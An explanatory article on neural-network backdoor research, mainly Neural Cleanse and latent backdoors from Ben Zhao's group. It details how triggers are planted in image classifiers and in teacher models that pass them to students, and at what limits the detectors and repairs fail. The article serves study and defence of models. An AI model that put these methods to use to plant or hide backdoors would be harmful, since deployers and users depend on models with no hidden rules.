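# Neural Cleanse and latent backdoors: the backdoor research of Ben Zhao's SAND Lab

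## What a backdoor is, and what was known before 2019

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that somebody trains into a neural network to change its output only when a particular pattern appears in the input. On every other input, the network behaves as its user expects. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago published two papers on backdoors in 2019. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a method for detecting a backdoor in a trained network. *Regula Sub-rosa*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, describes latent backdoors, which remain incomplete in a shared model until a customer adapts it. Both papers report tests on image classifiers and respond to attacks and defences that other researchers had published in 2017 and 2018.

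Zhao runs the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) with Haitao (Heather) Zheng. Zhao came to the University of Chicago in 2017 from the University of California, Santa Barbara. His earlier work included peer-to-peer networks and online social networks, and according to the University of Chicago's *Ben Zhao* page, he has spent most of his time since 2016 on security and privacy in machine learning and mobile systems. Bolun Wang, a student with ties to both universities, is the first author of Neural Cleanse, which Shawn Shan also worked on. Yuanshun Yao is the first author of the latent-backdoor paper, and Huiying Li worked on both papers. The University of Chicago announced Neural Cleanse in *Computer Scientists Design Method to Close Backdoors in AI-Based Security*, shortly before the paper's presentation in May 2019, and knew of no criminal use of a backdoor at the time.

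The lab later built tools that tamper with training data on behalf of the people who made it. *Glaze* (2023) slightly alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) needed fewer than 100 altered images, and no trigger, to make an image generator draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. Zhao has linked an older tool of this kind, Fawkes, which cloaks personal photographs against face recognition, to the backdoor research. The project poster *Hidden Rules in Neural Networks as Attacks and Adversarial Defenses* (Zhao, Lopes and Zheng, 2022) presented "backdoor as a defense" as a new concept and listed Fawkes among the project's results.

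### Classifiers and hidden rules

An image classifier takes a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. The picture enters as a row of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers. Layer *i* computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

which means that it multiplies the previous layer's numbers a_(i−1) by a table of weights w_i, adds offsets b_i, and applies a simple non-linear function φ. Each number in a_i is the output, or activation, of one neuron. Taken together, the numbers are the layer's internal features. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to more complex shapes. The last layer converts the features it receives into one probability per label, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

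During training, the trainer feeds the network a large set of labelled images and adjusts the weights to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. The user then checks the network on a validation set, a smaller set of labelled images that were not used in training. The user can learn little from reading the weights, because no single weight corresponds to a rule like "red octagon means stop".

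Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label any traffic sign "speed limit" if the sign has a small yellow square stuck on it. The square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. The attack success rate is the percentage of images with the square that the classifier labels "speed limit". Clean accuracy is the percentage of images without the square that it labels correctly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a drop there would give the user a reason to reject the model.

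Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misreads them. The more reliable way to tell them apart is by whether anyone altered the model. A backdoor trigger works only because somebody put the rule into the network first, whereas an adversarial example requires no change to the network. Wang and colleagues make this distinction and add that an adversarial alteration works on only one image, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. This second difference doesn't always hold, because researchers had already found single "universal" perturbations that fool an untampered network on many images.

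Ordinary data poisoning needs no trigger. If an attacker adds photographs of Barack Obama labelled "Bill Gates" to the training set, the trained network mistakes Obama for Gates whenever Obama appears, and a user who tests it on Obama will notice. An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, as in the first attack below.

### BadNets and the Trojan Attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network or downloads one already trained. The malicious trainer adds a trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains on the mixture of clean and altered images. To explain why this can work, Gu and colleagues describe two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, with a final step in which the second can override the first. The trainer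 cannot deliver such a pair because the user has specified the architecture, but training on the mixed data gets a single network to do both tasks.

On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues' backdoored networks mislabelled more than 99% of the images that carried the trigger. In the attacks that turned one chosen digit into another, the error rate on clean digits exceeded that of a network without a backdoor by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then tested American traffic signs with three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop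 sign with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets requires control over the original training. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that does not. The attacker downloads a published model, modifies it and republishes it, without ever seeing the original training data. The main difference from BadNets is that the trigger is partly computed. The attacker chooses its outline and position, and an optimisation sets its pixel values to drive a few selected neurons inside the network to very high activations. A short retraining then ties these neurons to the target label, using synthetic images derived from the model in place of the missing data. An arbitrary logo would work badly as a trigger because it changes most neurons' activations only slightly, and making such a weak signal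 decide the output would take weight changes large enough to harm the network's performance on normal inputs.

The whole procedure took minutes to hours, while training the original models had taken weeks or months. Liu and colleagues applied it to five networks, which recognised faces, recognised speech, estimated age, judged the attitude of a sentence and steered a car. The altered networks gave the attacker's answer on 96.58% of the original data when it carried the trigger, and made on average 2.35% more errors on the clean test data.

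Testing on a validation set misses both attacks because none of the images contain the trigger. Adding more clean images does not help, and a user cannot try every possible trigger, since it may have any shape, colour or position. The Trojan Attack does, however, lower accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues measured 70.8% and 71.4% for two trojaned face models shared by the attack's inventors, against 77.2% for the original model. That gap is large, but only someone who also has the original model can detect it.

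### Transfer learning and inherited weaknesses

Few organisations train a large classifier from scratch. They usually use transfer learning, in which a user adapts a large pretrained model, the teacher, into a student model for their own task. The student consists of the first *N* − 1 of the teacher's *N* layers and a new final layer for the student's own labels. The user then trains the student on local data, usually with the first *K* layers frozen, meaning they stay unchanged from the teacher. Yao and colleagues note that Google's and Facebook's tutorials recommended the extreme case, freezing every layer except the new final one.

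Transfer learning can greatly reduce the data a new model needs. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes a student model trained to recognise 65 people from ten photographs of each. The student was built on VGG-Face, a 16-layer teacher model trained on 2.6 million images, and reached 93.47% accuracy. Without the teacher's weights, the same architecture did little better than guessing, with an accuracy of 1% according to the paper's conference slides.

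Student models can inherit their teachers' faults along with their features. Gu and colleagues had already tested this with a backdoor. They took a backdoored network for American signs, retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, and found 74.9% accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger made much less difference to a student of a clean teacher, whose accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.2%. Amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger lowered the backdoored student's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The backdoor therefore survived in a weakened form, making the student unreliable on triggered signs without steering it to a label of the attacker's choice.

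The 2018 paper from Zhao's group, presented at the USENIX Security conference, attacked students by another path. It uses adversarial examples, so there is no backdoor and nobody tampers with any model. The attacker knows the teacher, which is public, and cannot see inside the student. Let T_K(x) be the internal features that the teacher produces at layer *K* for an image x. The attacker takes a source image x_s and an image x_t of the target, and looks for an altered source x′ that solves

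minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here D measures the distance between two sets of features, d measures how distorted the image looks to a person, and P caps that distortion. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if x′ and x_t produced identical features at the last frozen layer, every later layer would treat them identically, whatever the student had learned. In practice the match is imperfect because P is small, and the attack's success depends heavily on how much of the teacher the student keeps.

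| Student task | Layers frozen | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% |
| Flowers | none | 1.1% |

Users with little data can seldom defend against the attack by retraining every layer, because the model loses too much accuracy. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, a face model that retrained only the last layer was 97.69% accurate, but unfreezing two more layers cut accuracy to 19.1%. Wang and colleagues instead proposed training the student so that its internal features differ from the teacher's. On faces, this lowered the attack's success rate from 92.6% to 30.87% and reduced accuracy by 2.86 points, according to their slides. The slides also report that the attack had success rates above 88% against students built by following the tutorials of three machine-learning services,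 and that the group disclosed its findings to Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

### Fine-Pruning, a cure without a diagnosis

The main defense proposed before 2019 was based on a finding in BadNets. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reasoned that a defender could remove such neurons without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by average activation, and removes them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images begins to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the network by briefly training it further on clean images.

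The second step is there because pruning alone is easy to defeat. The same researchers built an attack that packs normal and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons, so that the quiet ones are decoys. Against this attack on a face model, pruning did not disable the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. Clean images do not activate the neurons of an ordinary backdoor, so the extra training leaves their weights as they are. The combination did better than either on the ordinary backdoors:

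| Network | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign row is a stricter test of the defense than the others, because that attack counted any wrong answer as a success. Still, Liu and colleagues did not rule out that a more sophisticated attacker could build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, and they tested only one family of architectures. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their own traffic-sign model, accuracy dropped rapidly as they pruned. The two results may not conflict, since the earlier network classified signs into three types and theirs into 43.

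A more basic problem is that Fine-Pruning assumes the model is infected. The defender never learns whether there was a backdoor, which label it targeted or what the trigger looked like, and so cannot measure whether the backdoor was removed. The Trojan Attack paper suggested detecting backdoors by checking whether a network's mistakes lean towards one label, but Wang and colleagues found that this consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign model. Another proposed method, Activation Clustering, looks for poisoned images by the unusual neuron activity they cause. Yao and colleagues point out that it needs the full training set, including the poisoned images, which someone who has only downloaded the model does not have.

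## Neural Cleanse, 2019: detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Neural Cleanse works on a trained model, without the poisoned training images. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to test and modify the model. The defender wants to detect any backdoor, identify its target label and trigger, and disable it.

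The central idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Suppose a sticker of 4×4 pixels turns every traffic sign into "speed limit". Then changing 16 pixels is enough to move any image to that label, whatever sign it shows. A clean label such as "yield" has no such shortcut, and a single pattern that turns every other sign into "yield" will probably have to cover much more of the image. If δ_t is the size of the smallest pattern that moves images of all other labels to label t, and |T_t| is the size of the attacker's trigger for t, Wang and colleagues expect that

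δ_t ≤ |T_t| ≪ δ_i for every uninfected label i

The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor, because the attacker's own trigger is one pattern that makes the model assign the target label. The second rests on the assumptions that attackers prefer small triggers, which people are likely to overlook, and that clean labels are hard to reach. Several of the failures described below occur when the second inequality doesn't hold.

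### The search for the smallest trigger

The defender cannot measure δ_t directly and estimates it by trigger inversion. For a suspected target label y_t, an optimiser looks for the mask m and the pattern Δ that

minimise ℓ(y_t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m| over the clean images x

The expression inside f is the image with a candidate trigger applied. For each pixel, Δ holds a colour and m holds a number between 0 and 1. Where m is 1, the colour in Δ replaces the original pixel; where m is 0, the pixel stays the same; values in between blend the two. Attackers at the time used only 0 and 1, but an optimiser that works by small adjustments needs the values in between.

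The network's prediction for the altered image is f(…), and the loss ℓ is small when the network confidently predicts y_t. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. An opaque 4×4 square has an L1 norm of 16. Without this term, the optimiser could cover the whole image with something that looks like y_t. The weight λ sets the penalty for a large mask, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as y_t.

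The result is the reversed trigger for y_t. The search finds one for every label, including the clean labels, because a large enough pattern can make the model assign images to any label. The defender therefore repeats the search for each label and compares the sizes of the reversed triggers.

### Picking out the infected label

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the reversed triggers have sizes 12, 60, 75, 82, 90, 96, 104, 110, 121 and 130 (invented numbers). The median is 93. The distances from the median are 81, 33, 18, 11, 3, 3, 11, 17, 28 and 37, and their median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 17.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 25.9, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 25.9, so the label with the trigger of size 12 has an index of 81/25.9,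 or 3.1. Neural Cleanse flags this label because its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, and it classifies the model as infected.

Using the median makes the test less sensitive to outliers. With the mean and standard deviation, the same label would score only about 2.2, because its small size pulls the mean down and widens the spread. But the test can still miss a backdoor. If the first label's size were 50 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the label would score 1.7. Neural Cleanse would then pass the model as clean, even though that label would still have the smallest trigger of the ten.

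### Results on six infected models

Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They infected four themselves with the BadNets method: a digit classifier (MNIST), a classifier of German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two face classifiers (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face models that the inventors of the Trojan Attack had shared, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six infected models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. In the main experiments, the search used training images. A defender may not have these, but the search separated infected from clean models equally well with half of the test images.

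The reversed triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' own, with success rates above 97.5%. They did not always look the same:

| Model | Labels | Size of original trigger | Size of reversed trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
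| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

The last column compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most for the original trigger with the 1% that matter most for the reversed one. It divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list, so 1 would mean identical lists. In the BadNets models, the reversed trigger appeared in the same place as the original and used largely the same neurons. PubFig's reversed trigger was less than a third of the original size, presumably because part of the square was enough to activate the backdoor. In the Trojan Attack models, the search found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the image. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack forcing a few neurons to very high activations, which also disturbs other neurons and lets many patterns besides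 the intended one activate the backdoor.

Searching every label is slow. YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full analysis of the Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds an approximate pattern early and spends most of its time refining it. They therefore ran a short search on every label, then a full search on only the 100 labels with the smallest patterns and 100 random labels needed to estimate the spread of pattern sizes. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and barely changed the anomaly index (3.92 against 3.91).

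### How much the threshold of 2 can bear

Wang and colleagues get the statistics backwards when they say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. A model with 1,283 labels would therefore produce about 29 false alarms by chance. On the infected YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one. The faster version flagged nine.

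But the close match between 29 and 23 may be a coincidence. The clean YouTube Face model has as many labels, and none scored above 2. Trojan Square produced one false alarm, where the same arithmetic predicts about 60. Trigger sizes evidently do not follow a normal distribution, and their spread differs from model to model. Jones (2019) points out in *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* that the MAD rule assumes a symmetric distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of trigger sizes is asymmetric, since sizes cannot fall below zero, but cite statistical work that supports using the MAD anyway. In Jones's simulations, the rule also raised more false alarms in samples of only eight values when few or none were real outliers, which is a reason for caution with a ten-label classifier like the MNIST model.

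The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb that worked on these models. A cutoff of 3 would also have caught all six infected ones. The evidence on false alarms is limited because the two Trojan Attack models started from the same clean network, which leaves five distinct clean models. Zero false alarms in five models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Wang and colleagues do not consider wrongly flagged labels a serious problem, since these labels really are easier to reach than the rest and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That is a reasonable answer for a user who will repair the model anyway, but less so for one deciding whether to reject it.

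### Three remedies

A user who finds a backdoor could discard the model, but may have no replacement and no data to train one. Wang and colleagues therefore use the reconstructed trigger to build an input filter and to repair the model in two ways.

The filter leaves the model unchanged and rejects images that activate certain neurons above a cutoff. These are the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the reversed trigger. On traffic signs, their average activation was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the reversed trigger and 304 for images with the attacker's trigger. With the cutoff set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on the BadNets models. On the two Trojan Attack models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

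The first repair is neuron pruning. With Fine-Pruning, the defender had to guess which neurons belonged to a backdoor from their inactivity on clean images. Here the defender can rank neurons by their response to the reversed trigger, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero one by one until the trigger stops working. On GTSRB, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought attack success close to zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. The top 1% had been enough to activate the backdoor, but more had to be removed because networks are redundant and lower-ranked neurons can take over. On YouTube Face, where that layer has only 160 neurons, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, which is further from the output, worked better. It brought attack success below 1% on all four BadNets models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The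 defender may have to try several layers to find one that works.

Pruning failed on Trojan Square. Removing 30% of the neurons reduced the reversed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers reach the target label through mostly different neurons (their overlap is 0.104), so disabling one set leaves the other working. A real defender, who would have no copy of the attacker's trigger, would see only the drop to 10.1% and could easily conclude that the repair had worked.

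In the second repair, unlearning, further training determines which weights change. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training images (all of them for PubFig), added the reversed trigger to a fifth of these, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the mixture for one pass. For comparison, they also trained on clean images alone.

| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean images only | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
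|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54%, 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51%, 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50%, 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69%, 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80%, 79.20% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40%, 78.80% |

These figures are for the attacker's own trigger, so they measure what the defender cares about. On the BadNets models, the reversed trigger accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success, since training on clean images alone left it above 93%. The backdoors in the Trojan Attack models are much more fragile because they depend on a few specially tuned neurons, which ordinary training resets.

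Unlearning gave the best results of the three remedies and took a tenth to a hundredth of the computation needed to train a new model, but it needs more data than detection does. Ten percent of the training set for the Trojan Attack models would be about 260,000 photographs. Few people who download a model will have that many, although Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data generally made little difference.

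### Five harder cases

Wang and colleagues then varied the attack in five ways, each aimed at an assumption of their own method.

To test whether a more complicated trigger would defeat the optimiser, the researchers replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models, and unlearning cut attack success to below 4.2%. Neural Cleanse also worked against triangular and checkerboard triggers, which the researchers tested on GTSRB.

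The trigger's size matters more. As the white square on GTSRB grew from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, the reversed trigger grew with it. Beyond 14×14, about 19% of the image, the infected label no longer stood out from the clean ones, like the invented label at 50. The limit depends on the size of the clean labels' reversed triggers, which tend to be larger in models with many labels. Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues note that people would generally notice a trigger that big, but they leave open whether an attacker could make a large trigger inconspicuous.

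An attacker can also infect several labels, each with its own trigger. Detection became very difficult on GTSRB with more than 8 infected labels out of 43. The limits were 3 of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The test fails well before half the labels are infected because the infected labels increase the MAD, which the test uses to scale its scores. In the invented example, replacing the sizes 60 and 75 with 12 gives three infected labels out of ten. The MAD rises to 22.5, and each infected label scores 2.4. If the size 82 also becomes 12, the MAD rises to 32.5, the score drops to 1.7, and the test misses all four infected labels.

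Trigger inversion still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label in these models, and a person could have recognised the triggers by looking at them. A cautious user can also skip the test and apply unlearning to every label. When Wang and colleagues did this on a GTSRB model with all 43 labels infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

When several triggers lead to the same label, Neural Cleanse can miss some of them, because each search returns only one pattern. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with nine white squares in different positions, all leading to one label. One round of detection and repair removed only one trigger. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%, so a user should rerun the detector after each repair.

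Their last variation was a source-specific backdoor, which works only on images of certain labels, for example turning stop signs into speed-limit signs while leaving yield signs alone. The standard search can miss it because it looks for a pattern that works on more than 99% of images from all the other labels. The remedy is to search each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on a single backdoored pair in MNIST. The University of Chicago's announcement describes this pairwise comparison as the normal procedure, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of labels. For YouTube Face, the search would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours on the same graphics card. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would reduce the extra factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but leave its detailed evaluation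 to future work.

### The claim to be first

Wang and colleagues call Neural Cleanse the first "robust and generalizable" system for detecting and mitigating backdoors. The university's announcement went further and wrongly called the lab the first to fight back. Fine-Pruning was older, and two other defences had appeared in November 2018. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) presented Activation Clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, presented a method that finds poisoned images by a statistical trace in the network's internal features, removes them and retrains the network.

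Both methods need the poisoned training set. Chen and colleagues also claimed to be the first to detect poisoned data and repair the model without any trusted data. Neural Cleanse needs trusted images but no poisoned ones. Its claim to be first is strongest for cases where a user receives a finished model and wants to know whether it is safe.

The claim that the method is "generalizable" has less support. All six models classify images, and five of the six triggers are squares. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of data would need a new description of how a trigger alters an input and a new measure of its size, and that attackers might find countermeasures beyond the five the paper tests. The claim that the method is "robust" held for some of those five variations and failed for others at limits the paper reports.

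In outside tests, *TABOR* (2019) reported that Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors when the trigger's size, shape or position changed, and that it flagged a clean model. Neural Cleanse remains a standard test for new attacks, and recent ones evade it. *Checkerboard* (2026), which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, produced infected models with anomaly indices of only 0.96 and 1.12. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Neural Cleanse constructs a working trigger for every class, clean or infected. In the abstract of a talk on both 2019 papers, Zhao called Neural Cleanse the first robust tool for detecting a wide range of backdoors, and added that his group's own latent backdoors could evade it.

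## Latent backdoors, 2019 to 2026: triggers that survive transfer learning

Zhao's group designed latent backdoors to overcome the obstacle transfer learning poses to attackers. BadNets and the Trojan Attack connect a trigger to an output label, but a user who builds a student model discards the teacher model's output layer. The label an attacker wants, such as a particular employee of a company, is usually missing from the teacher anyway. In Gu and colleagues' test with Swedish traffic signs, an ordinary backdoor survived only in a weakened form. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker using an ordinary backdoor would have to reach the student in the short time between its training and its deployment.

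### A trigger tied to features

Their alternative ties the trigger to the target's internal features instead of its label. Suppose the target is a person whom the teacher does not recognise. The attacker collects photographs of this person and alters the teacher so that, at an internal layer K_t, any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a real photograph of the target:

T_Kt(x with trigger) ≈ T_Kt(x_t)

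Here x is any image, and the rest of the notation follows the group's 2018 attack. That attack relied on a similar match but left the teacher unchanged, so it had to compute a new alteration for every image. In the latent backdoor attack, the altered teacher keeps its original labels. Its backdoor is incomplete because no label corresponds to the target's features yet.

The paper states as a lemma that the latent backdoor becomes a working one with high probability if the student freezes at least the first K_t layers and has the target among its labels. The reasoning is the same as for the 2018 attack. A triggered image and a real photograph of the target still produce nearly the same features at layer K_t, so the later layers treat them alike, and a student that recognises the target will also give the target's label to the triggered image.

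This argument is informal. It does not limit how much the two sets of features may differ, and later layers could magnify a small difference. The evidence for the lemma's "high probability" therefore comes from the experiments.

One infected teacher model can pass the backdoor to every student model that adds the target class, even years later. The group's conference slides give the example of a doctoral student who plants a backdoor targeting Ben Zhao's face in a public teacher model. Five years later, the university's face recognition system mistakes the doctoral student for Zhao and lets them approve their own thesis.

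### Experiments on four tasks

*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) appeared at the CCS security conference in November 2019. The main results are the same in the preprint, the conference slides and Huiying Li's doctoral thesis, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023).

The trigger was a square covering 4% of the image. Yao and colleagues measured attack success on images from outside the student model's own data, for example by testing a model trained on American traffic signs with German ones.

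| Student's task (teacher's task) | Layers frozen | Images of the target | Attack success | Attack success with one image | Clean accuracy, infected and clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 (digits 0–4) | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3%, 96.0% |
| American signs (German signs) | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6%, 84.7% |
| Faces (other faces) | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8%, 97.4% |
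| Irises (faces) | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8%, 90.4% |

When the attacker had only one image of the target, the attack did worst on digits, with a success rate of 46.6%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the digit network, which leaves less room to adjust its features. Even 46.6% overstates the trigger's effect. The student model could output only the labels 5 to 9 but was tested on images of 0 to 4, so every image received one of five wrong labels. If the target were chosen at random, an average of one fifth of the images would receive its label without the trigger.

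The paper describes students of infected and clean teachers as comparable in clean accuracy. That is fair for three of the tasks, but the face student's accuracy fell from 97.4% with a clean teacher to 91.8% with an infected one, more than tripling its error rate. The slides mark this 5.6-point drop directly below the claim that the attack does not compromise accuracy. A user who had a reason to check could notice the drop by training a second student from a clean copy of the teacher.

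In these experiments, the attacker's images of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. Three further tests used images from other sources:

- For traffic signs, the researchers photographed American stop signs with a smartphone. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 16 photographs and 67.1% with one.
- For irises, eight students in the lab photographed their own eyes to train the student model, while the attacker's five images came from portraits found online. The success rate was 90.8%, or 77.1% with one image.
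- For politicians, the student model learned 13 faces from online videos, and the attacker had ten low-resolution portraits of the target. The success rate was 99.8%, or 90.0% with one portrait.

In the politicians test, a hypothetical attacker who wants to impersonate a future president plants backdoors for several candidates. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with up to three targets and still succeeded 60% of the time with nine.

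These tests model the attacker's photographs more realistically than the rest of the attack. The student model always froze exactly the layers that the attacker had planned for, and the paper describes no test with a printed trigger in front of a camera, like Gu and colleagues' Post-it. The target label was the stop sign, so a successful attack would make a car stop for no reason. Li's thesis changes the example to a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, which is more dangerous, but the group did not test this.

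### Four defences

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a trigger for each label, but an infected teacher has no label for the target. Li confirmed that Neural Cleanse detected nothing in the teacher, or in a student that lacked the target's label. On a student that had the label, it reconstructed a pattern very different from the attacker's trigger. Yao and colleagues suggest that a search from the input to the final label cannot detect a manipulation that ends at an intermediate layer.

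For the student, this explanation is doubtful. Once the backdoor works, the attacker's square moves nearly every image to the target label, so the search has a small pattern to find. Neural Cleanse had detected much larger triggers in other face models. It can also detect a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger accurately, as it did with the Trojan Attack models, so a reversed trigger that looks wrong does not necessarily mean the backdoor was missed. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives an anomaly index for the infected student or reports whether unlearning with the reversed trigger would have disabled the backdoor. The evidence that Neural Cleanse fails is therefore strong for teachers but much weaker for students.

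Fine-Pruning reduced the attack's success only after removing a quarter of the neurons, and the student's accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. The researchers also tried blurring every image to disrupt the trigger. Blurring strong enough to push attack success below 20% left accuracy below 65%.

The defence that worked was to retrain more layers than the teacher's publisher recommended. With the backdoor at layer 14 of 16, attack success fell to 0% if the user retrained any earlier layer, because the features at layer 14 then change during training and the lemma no longer applies. But accuracy also falls as the user retrains more layers on the same amount of data, and the user does not know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues suggest simulating the attack on the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer where it works. In their tests, this was always one of the last three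 layers. They could not make the attack work well at earlier layers, which output far more numbers, but think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

The threat therefore depends heavily on how users train their student models. Freezing most layers was already common in 2019, and an attacker who published a teacher model could encourage it, because publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze. But a user with enough data to retrain the whole network would have removed the backdoor without knowing it existed.

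### Backdoors in models that keep changing

Many owners also keep training a model after they deploy it, because the data it receives change over time. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, another paper from Zhao's group, studied how long ordinary backdoors survive such updates. They began with a simplified mathematical case. If a share α of the training data is poisoned, the distance between the poisoned model's weights θ_mix and the weights θ* that clean data would have produced has an upper limit:

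‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α·‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (α·σ_p + (1 − α)·σ_b)

L_p is the loss on poisoned data, and its gradient ∇L_p(θ*) measures how strongly those data would change the clean weights. σ_p and σ_b measure the curvature of the losses on poisoned and clean data. The limit rises with α, so heavier poisoning can move the weights further, and fine-tuning may need more steps to undo it. With enough steps on clean data, the weights return as close to θ* as the owner likes. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, but the losses of deep neural networks are not strongly convex.

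Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. They planted three kinds of backdoor, then updated each model repeatedly with clean images that changed slightly each time, for example by rotating the digits another four degrees. Attack success declined over the updates while clean accuracy held steady. Backdoors with conspicuous triggers lasted longer, and backdoors faded sooner when the data changed more. Very heavy poisoning also made them fade sooner, contrary to the theory.

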